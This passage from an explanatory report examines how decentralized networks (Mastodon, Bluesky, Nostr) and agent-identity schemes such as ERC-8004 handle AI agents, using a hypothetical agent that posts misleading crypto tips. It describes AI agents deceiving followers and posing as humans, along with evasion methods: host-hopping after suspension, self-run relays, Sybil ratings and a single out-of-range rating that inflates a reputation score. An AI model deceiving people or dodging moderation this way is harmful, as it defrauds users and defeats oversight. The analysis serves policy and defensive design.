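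Lists have become easier to apply since then. Hof (2026) reports in *Fediverse News* that PeerTube, the fediverse's video-sharing software, gained shared moderation lists in the summer of 2026, and that its administrators can now subscribe to blocklists and keyword lists. Subscribing saves a volunteer hours of work, but any mistake in a list spreads to every subscriber.

Blocklists are of limited use against an individual agent because they list servers, not accounts. If the operator of the tip-posting agent sets up their own server, maintainers can use a blocklist to warn hundreds of administrators about it, at least until the operator buys another domain. But if the agent has one account among thousands on a respectable server, no sensible maintainer will list that server, so each administrator has to deal with the account separately.

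### The volunteers behind the rules

Handling AI agents depends on moderators with little time. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, summarizes an October 2026 IFTAS survey of more than 400 servers, which host about a third of all known fediverse accounts. Respondents named automated spam campaigns and generative AI agents as their main moderation challenges. Among servers with more than ten accounts, 58% had all-volunteer moderation teams.

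Of the servers that reported their finances, 65% also lose money every month, and together they spend about €85,000 a month against €37,000 in revenue. When asked how their community duties had affected them over the previous year, 27% of respondents said they had felt close to burnout, and another 14% said they had experienced it. Operators said it helped to be able to step away and trust someone else to take over.

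These figures describe only the people who chose to answer. IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) invited anyone who runs a community to take part anonymously and let them skip any question. Exhausted moderators may have been especially keen to respond, or too tired to do so. The previous year's survey suggests that the strain is not new. IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026) reported an average of one moderator for every 3,500 users and found that one in five administrators and moderators had suffered trauma or exhaustion. The two surveys worded the question about mental health differently, so the figures don't show whether burnout has increased.

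Many moderators are willing to give up some independence in exchange for help. In the 2026 survey, 60% wanted to hand over defence against bots and spam to shared services, and 67% wanted tools that would give trusted people from other servers some moderator access. Shared services could detect patterns that a single server can't, such as the same application text arriving at fifty servers. But they would also concentrate influence in a few organizations, and users often joined the network to get away from that kind of concentration.

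### Local judgement and uneven protection

There is a good case for letting each server decide about agents. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from Mastodon and Bluesky about seven uses of generative AI, such as correcting the spelling of a post or summarizing a feed. Participants seldom accepted or rejected the technology as a whole. Their answers depended on what the AI did, how it entered the shared space and what people used it for. None of the seven scenarios involved an account that an agent runs by itself, and opinions of those may well be harsher. Still, a single rule for the entire fediverse seems unlikely to suit both a server for programmers who test agents and a support group whose members want to be sure they are talking to people.

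The drawback is that protection depends on where someone has an account. One server may ban the tip-posting agent, another may limit it, and a third may recommend it to newcomers, though its tips are equally misleading on all of them. Servers also differ in their technical resources. The administrator of the Italian server mastodon.uno, who posts as amministratore (2026), wrote during the attacks of September 2026 that some of the better-equipped Mastodon servers had overcome the problem, while poliverso.org was still under attack and had gone offline several times in a few days. Members of a small server can lose access to their accounts through no fault of their own because its administrator can't keep up with the attacks.

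Leaving moderation to each server works reasonably well for deciding whether a community wants agents at all, but badly against an agent that harms people on many servers, because each group of moderators has to discover the problem and respond separately.

Other servers can respond by defederating from the agent's server, but how much harm this does depends on who else uses that server. If the operator runs a server with only the agent on it, other administrators can block it without hurting anyone else. Blocking a server with five thousand members cuts all of them off from their friends and readers on the blocking server, though most have never heard of the agent. Zhang and colleagues note that people whose server is blocked by the most popular ones lose access to a large part of the network. An operator who wants an agent to be hard to block therefore has a reason to put it on a large,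 general-purpose server.

The threat of defederation can still give moderators of an agent's home server a reason to remove its account, since they risk having their whole community cut off if they ignore reports about it. The threat only works if they care about their connections and have the time to respond. In October 2026, many accounts on the server TechHub sent spam, and its moderators could not simply ban them all because attackers had taken the accounts over from legitimate users, as Hof describes. Any server that blocked TechHub to stop the spam would also have cut off those users.

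Mastodon also has an optional mode in which a server exchanges posts only with servers its administrator has approved. This would keep out an agent on a new server without anyone having to identify the agent first. But it would also shut out a new server run by a few friends until somebody approved it, and the fediverse would lose much of the openness that lets people start their own servers.

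## What can be done where accounts do not depend on one server, as on Bluesky and Nostr?

If a server removes an account on Bluesky or Nostr, the owner can move to another server and keep the same identity and followers. Moderation therefore depends mainly on who is willing to carry or display the account. One company still makes most of those decisions on Bluesky, while relay owners and individual users make them on Nostr.

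### The parts of a Bluesky account

On Mastodon, one server holds an account's name, stores its posts and shows them to readers. The AT Protocol gives these jobs to separate services, which Newbold and Holmgren describe in *Authenticated Transfer* (2025):

- **Identity.** Each account has a permanent identifier. A public record for that identifier lists the account's current host and the key for checking its posts. The readable name, or handle, can change.
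- **Data host.** A personal data server stores the account's posts, likes and follows, and holds the key that signs them.
- **Relay.** A relay collects new posts from many hosts and passes them on in a single stream.
- **App server.** This service, which developers call an AppView, turns the stream into threads, search results and reply counts.
- **App.** The program on a reader's phone or in a browser determines which app server and labelers the reader uses by default.
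- **Labeler.** A labeler attaches labels such as "spam" to posts or accounts that other services store.

The separation is deliberate. In *AT Moderation Architecture*, Bryan Newbold, a protocol engineer at Bluesky who writes as bnewbold.net, includes among the design goals that no single organization should have unique control of moderation across the network.

### The tip-posting agent on Bluesky

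Suppose the tip-posting agent has an account on Bluesky's own host, and a follower who lost money reports it. The mildest response is a label. For each kind of label, readers can choose to hide the labeled content, see a warning, or ignore the label, according to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*. A label on the whole account puts a warning on every post, so it can warn existing followers, whom a Mastodon "limit" does not protect. But it only reaches people whose app uses the labeler that applied it. Bluesky's app always includes the company's own labeler, and each user can add up to nine others.

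Bluesky's own labeler is usually right when it labels a post, but it misses many harmful posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected its labels on 10.6 million posts from 2025. They reviewed 1,000 labeled posts and 1,000 random ones. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels, but the labeler had marked only 22.2% of the posts they considered harmful in the random sample. About nine in ten of the 10.6 million labels concerned sexual content or nudity, which software can recognize within seconds. The figures therefore don't show how often Bluesky catches a misleading investment tip, which is probably harder to spot.

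**App takedown.** The company that runs an app server can block everything the account publishes, for every app that uses the server, and can reject the agent's own requests. A labeler can also apply a takedown label, and the app server then withholds the posts from any app set to honour that labeler's takedowns. In both cases the posts stay on the agent's host and relays can keep passing them on, so a different app server can still show them.

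How much this matters depends on whether readers use a different app server. Blacksky is a community that runs its own services on the AT Protocol. In October 2025 Flux reported that Link, a Blacksky user in good standing, had become invisible there for almost a day. Bluesky's moderators had banned him, and Blacksky still depended on Bluesky to display posts. By contrast, *Aligning Profit and People*, a personal blog post, shows a post by the journalist Sarah Kendzior that was still visible on Blacksky after Bluesky had blocked her. Blacksky's *List of our services* now includes a complete app server of its own, so Blacksky can show its readers posts from accounts that Bluesky has banned.

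**Removal by the host.** The agent's host can suspend the account, which makes its stored posts unavailable and prevents it from publishing. The host also announces the suspension, and relays and app servers are supposed to follow it, so the account disappears from every application at once. A host has no way to take down a single post. (It can delete individual images and videos.)

An agent keeps its identity when a host suspends its account. Its operator can upload a copy of the account's data to a new host and change the identity record to point there, and the account then reappears with its old followers. To do this without the old host's help, the operator needs a backup of the data and independent control of the identity record.

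Paul Frazee of Bluesky was surprised to discover that the company had been suspending accounts entirely at the host level. He called this ineffective, because users can get around it by moving their accounts, and too broad, because it could also shut them out of unrelated applications. He announced that Bluesky would use takedown labels instead, except for legal problems and abuse of the network itself. He also wants suspended users to be able to move their accounts where hosts can allow it without inviting further abuse.

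A takedown in the app should be harder to escape by moving to a new host, since it applies to the account's permanent identifier, not its address. Bluesky's app server can still refuse to show the agent after the move. The operator can open a new account with a new identifier, but the agent then has to rebuild its following. Bluesky also looks for people who return this way, and permanently removed 14,659 accounts for this in 2025.

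**The agent's own host.** The operator could avoid being suspended by a host by running their own. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that a host for a few users needs only a little storage. Relay owners can respond by refusing all data from that host. Newbold reserves this step for hosts dedicated to persistent abuse of the network, and a host whose agent publishes one bad tip a day is unlikely to qualify.

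A Dutch experiment shows that Bluesky can act against accounts on hosts it doesn't run. Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) describes a host that the organization deliberately left open to anyone. In two months, 223 fake accounts registered there. They published nothing and followed about 36 accounts each, including one that posed as a trading service. Post-X Society concluded that they existed to make other accounts look popular. Bluesky had banned 167 of them by late November 2026. Since Post-X Society controlled the host, the bans must have taken effect in Bluesky's own services. Nobody showed that language models ran the fake accounts, and simple scripts could have done the same thing.

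None of these measures stops the agent's harness, but the services' records may help identify the operator. Newbold and Holmgren note that accounts can be pseudonymous, but hosts and apps are likely to see email and IP addresses. Authorities made 968 requests to Bluesky for user records in 2025, and the company treated 906 as valid. However, an operator who runs the agent's host also holds that host's records.

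### How much Bluesky the company still controls

People can now use Bluesky without relying on any of the company's servers. *Bluesky Report*, a newsletter issue on independent infrastructure, reported that the first people had done so after volunteers built their own relays and app servers. Running a host is cheap, but a relay that covers the entire network needs a lot of computing power, so far fewer people are likely to run one.

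Most Bluesky users still depend on the company. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) called itself the largest host of accounts and the default way to join the network, which had 41.4 million users. It also said that third parties host "the majority", but this appears to mean the majority of servers, since many of those servers hold only a few accounts. The company also runs relays, data streams and the programming interfaces that apps use to fetch posts.

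Bluesky's least visible power may be over identity. Most accounts have their identity record in a central directory. *A Blue Start* (2025) uses a copy of the directory made in October 2025, when Bluesky itself provided and maintained it. The directory's operator can't forge a change to a record, because the account's own keys must authorize it, but could refuse to record an account's move to a new host. The protocol also lets an account avoid the directory by basing its identity on an internet domain, but the company that registered the domain could then cause trouble.

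The tip-posting agent's scheme depends more on its audience than on its survival, and most potential buyers of its token read posts through Bluesky's app. A takedown there would ruin the scheme even if a few hundred people could still follow the agent on other apps. It would have much less effect on an agent whose followers already use an independent app.

### The automation label

In March 2026 Bluesky added a label for automated accounts to its app. According to a summary of the announcement in Bluesky Directory (2026), an independent newsletter, accounts can label themselves as automated, and the label appears on both the profile and the posts. Agents could already store such a label in their account data, but the app had not displayed it.

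The operator applies the label, either in the app's settings or with a few lines of code. Bluesky's *Build an Agent*, a guide for developers, calls this "a best practice" and says it helps users and moderation tools recognize automated accounts. The guide mentions no check or penalty for unlabeled accounts, so labeling is voluntary. As on Mastodon, the label doesn't identify the operator.

Bluesky is stricter about how bots behave. Bluesky's *Bots*, an older guide, allows a bot to like, repost or reply only when the other user has tagged it. The company's developer guidelines count any automated interaction that sends someone a notification as spam, and developers who violate its rules can lose access to its infrastructure. The tip-posting agent could satisfy both rules by publishing only on its own page, but it would still violate Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025), which prohibit content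 intended to defraud or mislead. Those guidelines apply only to Bluesky's own app and services, and moderators would have to recognize that the tips were dishonest.

### Who uses the label?

The available counts come from one blog, astral100. Its author claims to be an AI agent running on Claude, names a human operator, and carries the automation label. The author was also developing a labeler to judge accounts by their behaviour, and acknowledges a direct interest in arguing that the present label isn't enough.

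According to the blog, roughly 59% of the agents its author had tracked used the label. The blog doesn't give the number of agents or explain how the author found them, so nobody can calculate a margin of error or repeat the count. The true share among all AI-run accounts is probably lower, because an agent that announces itself is much easier to find than one that poses as a person.

In a second post on the blog, astral100 reports what happened when a user called surfdude29 asked several undisclosed bots to add the label. The post gives results for three accounts. Askew-AI complied within hours, while Promptslinger and Alexavee.me did not, though neither is known to have replied with a refusal. These results can't show how often bots comply, because there are only three and the accounts were picked for looking suspicious.

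The evidence that these two accounts were automated is stronger than the evidence about compliance. AT Protocol data is public, so surfdude29 could download each account's entire history. About 1,900 times, Promptslinger had liked a post, followed its author and replied, all within the same second, which a person could hardly do by hand. Alexavee.me tended to post six to ten seconds after the start of a minute. That fits a program that starts on a schedule and waits for a language model to answer, though an ordinary scheduling tool might leave a similar pattern.

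The blog argues that the system punishes honesty. Its main example is Amebo, an openly labeled bot that answered questions at a conference. Bluesky suspended Amebo on its first day and later restored it. The company gave no reason, so the label may not have been the cause. The blog more convincingly observes that a truthful label doesn't make an agent harmless. It describes Curation Lab, a labeled account that posted formulaic art criticism every two minutes and linked to a site selling crypto collectibles.

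Independent labelers can mark an agent without its operator's consent. astral100 lists several, including Skywatch Blue, which flags suspected automatic repliers and had about 7,859 subscribers. That is roughly one in 5,000 Bluesky users, so most potential victims of the tip-posting agent would never see the labeler's warning. Such labels can also hurt people whose writing merely looks automated. Another labeler, aimod.social, shut down after problems with false positives.

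### Operators who can be reached

Some people on Bluesky want a label that shows whether a human will answer for an agent. As astral100 describes the idea, the agent publishes a record that names its operator's account. A labeler then sends that account a private message, and if the operator replies, the labeler certifies the connection.

An account called Penny proposed three tiers for such labels. The blog gives their names but no exact tests. "Operator-claimed" seems to mean that the agent names an operator, "operator-verified" that the named account has confirmed it, and "operator-responsive" that the operator answers when contacted.

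The first tier is worth little by itself, since the tip-posting agent could name a stranger. The second rules out strangers who don't cooperate, but the operator could open a second account and have the agent answer messages sent to it. The third would help a follower most, because it gives them someone to complain to. But no tier would require a legal name or any money to compensate victims, and an operator can answer questions about bugs quickly and then disappear when the losses begin.

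These tiers are still a proposal. The closest working example the blog lists is Hailey's Moderation, a labeler that labels agents on request after a manual check. It may well suit developers who want people to trust their agents, but a dishonest operator has no reason to apply.

### Nostr: relays that can only refuse

Nostr has no central directory, and no company runs an app server that most people use. An account is only a key pair, so relays can refuse its posts but cannot delete the account. The developers publish the protocol's rules as numbered documents called Nostr Implementation Possibilities (NIPs), and programmers choose which to adopt.

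A relay's owner decides what it will store. Under NIP-11, a relay can publish its conditions, such as payment, a login or a limit on who may write to it. Under NIP-42, a user logs in by signing a challenge, which proves that they hold the private key without revealing a name. If one relay's owner bans the tip-posting agent's key, followers may not notice, because NIP-65 lets an account publish a list of the relays it writes to, and apps are supposed to look for its posts on those relays. An operator who also runs a relay can guarantee that at least one always accepts the agent.

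Entry conditions are hardest for newcomers to meet. An agent that already has a wallet can pay a relay's fee without human help, while a newcomer may not own any cryptocurrency. Relays that admit only approved keys are cheaper to join, but the newcomer has to know whom to ask for approval.

### Filtering by readers

Much of the protection on Nostr happens in the reader's app. NIP-51 defines mute lists, which can contain accounts, words, hashtags and conversations. Muting the tip-posting agent protects only the reader who mutes it, usually after that reader has seen what it does. Muting the token's name would also hide posts that warn against the token.

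Readers can also report an account publicly. NIP-56 suggests that an app might blur an account's photos when several of the reader's friends have reported it for nudity. It advises relays against acting on reports automatically, because people can easily game them. Someone could do this through a Sybil attack, which means creating many identities to gain influence. This is easy on Nostr, where making a new identity only requires generating a key. The agent's operator could also use false reports to silence the agent's critics.

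Nostr also has a counterpart to Bluesky's automation label. NIP-24 defines a "bot" profile field for accounts whose content is wholly or partly automated. Like Mastodon's flag, it depends on the account holder's honesty.

### Proof of work

Proof of work requires some computing time for each post. NIP-13 uses the post's identifier, a long number, called a hash, that a standard formula produces from the post's contents. The sender adds a counter to the post and keeps changing it until the hash begins with enough zeros in binary. A relay can check the hash with a single calculation and reject posts that have too few zeros.

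Each additional zero doubles the average work, so requiring *n* zeros takes about 2ⁿ attempts, or about 268 million for 28 zeros. A laptop that makes ten million attempts a second would need about 27 seconds per post, and a cheap phone that makes one million would need about four and a half minutes. Sending 10,000 spam posts from the laptop would take about three days.

Proof of work deters high-volume posting, so it would barely hinder the tip-posting agent, which does harm with few posts. The agent can spend half a minute on the calculation for its one daily tip. The newcomer with the cheap phone would be affected most, through longer waits and battery drain. NIP-13 lets senders have someone else do the calculation, perhaps for a fee, which helps phone users but also helps spammers with money.

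### Webs of trust

On Nostr, a web of trust determines whose posts a reader sees, not who may join. Follow lists are public under NIP-02, so an app can show replies only from accounts that the reader follows or that those accounts follow. This protects well against a Sybil attack, because a thousand fake accounts can follow one another and still be invisible to a reader if neither the reader nor the accounts they follow have followed any of them.

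Calculating such connections across millions of accounts is too much for most phones. NIP-85 therefore describes services that calculate scores for users, who each choose which service to trust. A popular scoring service could gain some of the influence that Bluesky's labeler has, though users could replace it without changing their account.

As with vouching on the fediverse, newcomers who know nobody have the hardest time. Their replies stay hidden until someone in the circle follows them, and people seldom follow an account they can't see.

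The tip-posting agent may already be in the web of trust. People followed it before they lost money, and a simple web of trust counts each follow as a recommendation to the follower's friends.

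## Can agents be made to identify themselves and their operators?

Several working systems let operators identify their agents, but none can force an unwilling operator to use it on a network that anyone may join. Most of these systems also prove less than they seem to, because a registration number or signed profile usually shows that someone controls a particular key or account, but not who that person is.

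### Three different claims

An identifier can help show that an account is an AI, that it is the same agent people dealt with before, or that a particular person is responsible for it. The automation labels on Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr only mark an account as automated, but a follower who lost money on the tip-posting agent's advice needs to know who is responsible for the agent.

It's also hard to define when an agent is still the same agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate four things that an identifier might track: the trained model, the agent's configuration, a particular running copy of the program, and the authority a person has delegated to it. The operator of the tip-posting agent could replace its model and keep its name, or run a thousand copies of one configuration. A key stays the same through these changes, so it is better evidence of who controls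 the agent than of how the agent will behave.

### What the main proposals can prove

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggested giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that leads to further information. The identifier would pick out one instance, much as an aircraft's identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747. Someone dealing with the system could look up its safety certifications, and someone investigating an accident could find out whom to contact. Such an ID could support all three claims, but only if whoever deployed the system supplied accurate information. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people.

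Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organizations find and message each other. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's skills and how to reach it. The operator can sign the card, which lets others check that nobody has altered it. However, Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorization to other systems. A card can name the organization behind an agent, but whoever writes the card supplies the name. Companies that sell domain names have proposed basing agent identity on them, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* notes that these companies have a commercial interest in the idea.

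**Signed credentials.** A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name whose holder uses a private key to prove control of it. A DID alone shows only that the same key is in use. An issuer can also sign a credential, a statement about the holder whose signature anyone can check with the issuer's public key.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a system of this kind that Kroehl's company has run since March 2026. In the sample credential, a bank authorizes a shopping agent to place orders. The credential limits the value of each transaction, allows 20 requests an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and expires after three months. It also gives an address where a shop can check whether the bank has revoked it.

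If the bank checked the operator's passport before signing, the credential is good evidence that a known person is responsible for the agent. But the signature proves only who issued the credential, and a careless issuer's signature is just as valid. MolTrust can report that an order exceeds the agent's authority, but the shop decides whether to refuse it.

**Know Your Agent** schemes are named after "know your customer", the identity checks that banks have to make. A company called Vouched, for example, sells similar checks for software agents. These schemes come closest to naming someone who answers for an agent, but they need a gatekeeper who can turn unverified agents away. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that conventional finance has such gatekeepers, because traders must open an account and pass checks, while decentralized finance lets any wallet take part. If the tip-posting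 agent trades from its own wallet through smart contracts, it does not have to go through a gatekeeper.

Even organizations willing to identify their agents often can't tell them apart. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% treat each agent as having its own identity.

The table sorts these schemes by the claims they support. The last row is ERC-8004, a set of public registries on blockchains.

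| Scheme | It is an AI | It is the same agent | A person answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation label | Operator's word | No | No |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Deployer's word | Yes, for one instance | If the record names a contact |
| A2A Agent Card | Operator's word | Same web domain or key | If the card truthfully names a provider |
| DID with signed credential | Issuer's word | Same key | If the issuer checked |
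| Know Your Agent | Verifier's word | Same credential | If the verifier checked |
| ERC-8004 | Owner's word | Same token, which the owner can sell | No |

### ERC-8004 step by step

ERC-8004 has far more registrations than its rivals have published, and anyone can inspect its records. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft in *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the standard is still a draft. Two of the three planned registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. By September they were running on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain services company Alchemy.

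To register the tip-posting agent, its operator sends a transaction from a wallet. The identity registry creates a token with the next free number and assigns it to that wallet, making the wallet's holder the agent's owner. The token can link to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. The owner writes this file and can change it at any time or omit it.

The blockchain therefore proves which wallet owns the registration, but it doesn't record the owner's legal name, and nobody checks that an AI is behind it. According to the text Ethereum publishes, the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. The payment address has a stronger check. An owner who wants to list a different wallet needs a signature from that wallet, so they can't list a stranger's wallet as the agent's own.

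In the reputation registry, a follower can rate the agent with a number and up to two tags to show what the number measures, and can link to a file with details such as proof of payment. An earlier draft required a client to get the agent's signed permission before leaving a rating, which would have let a dishonest agent shut out unhappy clients. In the deployed version, anyone with a wallet can rate the agent, including people who have never dealt with it, except its owner and anyone whose address the owner has authorized to manage it.

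A rater can withdraw a rating, though the record stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply. An app chooses which raters to count and gets the average of their ratings from the registry, which has no official score. According to Ethereum, an average of all raters' ratings is open to Sybil attacks.

The **validation registry** would let an agent's owner ask a named validator to check a piece of work and record a result from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the task or check proof of which code ran. Nobody can use this registry yet on the main networks. Singh reports that its designers withdrew it for rework, and *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, documentation from the large network Base, lists only the other two registries. Users would also have to decide whether to trust the validator. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, warns that someone could bribe a single validator and proposes using networks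 of independent ones.

Until validation works, all the information a follower can get from ERC-8004 about an agent's conduct comes from the agent's owner or from people the follower may not know.

### Millions of registrations, few working agents

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. The researchers did not check whether the services worked. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had never linked to a file. Among the Ethereum registrations with a usable description, 24.2% described something other than an agent, so a registration is weak evidence even that an AI exists.

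Ownership is concentrated too, with 1% of wallets holding 58.5% of the registrations on Ethereum. This isn't necessarily suspicious, since some platforms register agents in bulk and then transfer them to users. One account on Base, which the researchers linked to a platform called Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 registrations to separate addresses.

By the end of November 2026, ASPERN, a website that tracks automated finance, had counted 2,358,039 registrations. It covers more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did, so the difference between the totals doesn't measure growth. ASPERN also tried to contact 2,088 of the hosts where agents were supposed to be running, and 279 of them returned a successful response.

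A registration identifies an agent on only one blockchain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, notes that an agent on five blockchains has five unrelated numbers, and that a smart contract on one blockchain cannot check whether a number on another belongs to the same agent. The owner can list the other registrations in the agent's file, but nobody verifies the list. If the tip-posting agent has cheated people on Base, it can register on another network and start there with no ratings.

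### Fake reviewers and fresh starts

The ban on rating one's own agent applies only to addresses, so an operator can send a few cents to a second wallet and rate the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues found that a typical rating cost $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base.

Suppose ten followers have given the tip-posting agent an average of 80 out of 100, and an app recommends only agents that score at least 90. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, raising the average to a target *t* with ratings of 100 takes

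*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

fake ratings, rounded up. Here that is 10 × 10 / 10, or ten ratings, which would cost less than three cents on Base. A single rating would also do, because the registry accepts numbers far above 100. One rating of 190 brings the total to 990, and dividing that by eleven gives 90. A rival could use the same trick in reverse and ruin an honest agent with one hugely negative number.

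To estimate how much of this happens, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouped the wallets that shared a source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as likely Sybils. A shared source isn't proof of a shared owner, since an exchange may send many customers their first coins from the same address. But the largest groups also went through many agents giving the same scores and tags, as a script would. If apps ignored ratings from the flagged reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

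Requiring a receipt for every rating would help, since at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a task. An operator could still pay its own agent from a second wallet and get most of the money back, so receipts would make fake ratings more expensive but not impossible. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much trust can flow through a network of agents that vouch for each other. An operator can't increase the trust that honest agents extend to a group by adding fake identities to it. This limit has the same drawback for newcomers as the webs of trust on Nostr.

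If genuine complaints pile up anyway, the operator can abandon the registration and create another. Others can't tell the new agent from an honest newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) concludes that where people can easily create new identities, everyone has to distrust all newcomers. An operator can avoid that distrust by buying an existing registration. Singh points out that the ratings transfer with the sale, so an agent's clean history may have been earned by a previous owner.

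### How large would a deposit have to be?

Suppose the operator of the tip-posting agent can gain $5,000 by cheating the agent's followers once, and a new identity costs $5. The operator can then cheat, switch identities and come out $4,995 ahead, however bad the old identity's ratings are. A deposit that the operator can lose makes starting over more expensive.

Now suppose that every agent needs a deposit of *D* dollars, which a smart contract holds and pays to the victims if the operator is caught. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the operator can expect to make 5,000 − 5 − *pD* dollars. Cheating stops being profitable when *D* is greater than 4,995/*p*:

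| Chance of losing the deposit | Deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than $4,995 |
| 50% | more than $9,990 |
| 20% | more than $24,975 |
| 10% | more than $49,950 |

A deposit of $1,000 would not change the operator's decision even if detection were certain, because cheating would still earn $3,995. The figures are for an operator who keeps the $5,000 when caught, cares only about the average result, and gains nothing by staying honest. If an honest record were worth $2,000 in future business, the deposit needed to deter cheating at a 20% chance of detection would drop from $24,975 to $14,975.

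Deposits of this size would exclude many honest hobbyists. Those who could pay would risk losing the money through a mistake. With a deposit of $25,000, a 1% chance of wrongful forfeiture costs an honest operator $250 on average. Somebody would have to judge whether a bad tip was fraud or bad luck, which a smart contract can't do alone. The deposit would also have to stay locked until victims had had time to complain.

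With a deposit, victims could receive some compensation without anyone learning the operator's name. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar deposit for reviewers, who would lose it if someone successfully disputed their rating.

### Disclosure laws

Disclosure laws mostly concern whether something is an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

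The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing more time for machine-readable marks on the output of systems already on the market.

The tip-posting agent's posts are text, but its likes, payments and trades are harder to classify. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that Article 50 probably also covers web requests and browser actions, which it treats as outputs of the AI system. It also argues that labels would keep people from mistaking synthetic likes for human opinion. The main difficulty is that the marking duty refers to audio, images, video and text, and a payment isn't obviously any of these.

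GovAI also argues that labels must be verifiable, so that people can tell who created a label and whether anyone has tampered with it. It proposed wording for the code of practice that accompanies Article 50. The code, which first appeared in draft in December 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use their adherence to it as evidence of compliance. GovAI acknowledges that labels could become useless if most online content carried them.

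California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrower. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying or selling goods or services, or to influence their vote. The tip-posting agent might violate it by posing as a human investor, although it's debatable whether a crypto token counts as a good or a service. Clear disclosure is a complete defence, so the agent could announce that it is a bot and continue giving misleading tips. Only other laws, such as those against fraud, would then apply.

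Neither law requires the operator to publish a name, and both are hard to enforce against an operator who can't be found. Singapore's January 2026 guidelines go further. According to Kroehl, they call for each agent to have a verifiable identity and a record of whose authority it acted under. An agent on a federated network may have readers in all these places, and Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still violate China's labelling rules.

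### Should operators be able to stay anonymous?

Some operators have good reasons to hide their names. A dissident might run an agent that republishes banned news, and a public register of operators would give the police a list of people to arrest. Operators with nothing political to hide are also at risk, because anyone who can connect a name to a wallet can see every payment the wallet has made. Blockchain entries are permanent, so an operator whose name gets out can't remove it later.

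Of the three claims, only naming the operator endangers the dissident. A label saying that the account is an AI reveals little, and a stable pseudonym lets readers judge the agent by its record. This is a good reason to require operators to be named only where an agent can do serious harm, as Chan and colleagues suggested when they singled out financial transactions and contact with real people.

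That line is hard to draw for the tip-posting agent. A rule for agents that manage clients' money would not cover it, because it never holds its followers' money, while a rule for all agents that publish would also cover the dissident's agent.

As a compromise, an issuer could check the operator's documents, keep the name secret, and sign a credential certifying only that someone is accountable for the agent. Followers would see a pseudonym, and a court could order the issuer to reveal the name. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described a cryptographic tool for this, group signatures, in 1991. Any member of a group can sign a message without revealing which member signed it, but a designated authority can identify the signer if there is a dispute. Designers could also divide that power among several organizations so that no single one could expose an operator.

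The compromise depends on whose requests count as lawful. A process that lets courts identify fraudsters may also let some governments identify dissidents. Operators would look for an issuer in a country they trust or, if they were fraudsters, one that ignores all requests for names. Apps and exchanges would have to decide which issuers to accept, and the accepted issuers would have considerable power over who can run an agent. Thieves would also have a reason to attack the issuers' records. Even an honest issuer may have the wrong name on record, because the operator may have paid a stranger to show a passport.

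## What can outsiders see and verify about an agent's behaviour?

Outsiders can usually see what an agent posts and, if they know its blockchain address, what it buys and sells. They can rarely see its instructions or the messages its operator sends it, which they would need to tell a planned fraud from a bad guess. Special hardware can prove which program is running without revealing the program, but nobody has a reliable way to prove that a secret program is harmless.

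For the tip-posting agent, the possible evidence looks like this:

| Evidence | Who can read it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Almost anyone | What the agent recommended, and when | Whether a program wrote the posts, and for what purpose |
| Blockchain transactions | Anyone who knows the address | What the wallet bought and sold, and when | Why, and whether a person ordered the trade |
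| Operator's log | The operator, and anyone the operator shows it to | Instructions, model outputs and use of tools | Anything the operator didn't record or has deleted |
| Remote attestation | Anyone who receives the report | Which code a TEE loaded | What that code does |
| Audit | Anyone who receives the result | What the auditor found | What the auditor missed or never saw |

### Recognizing bots by their posts

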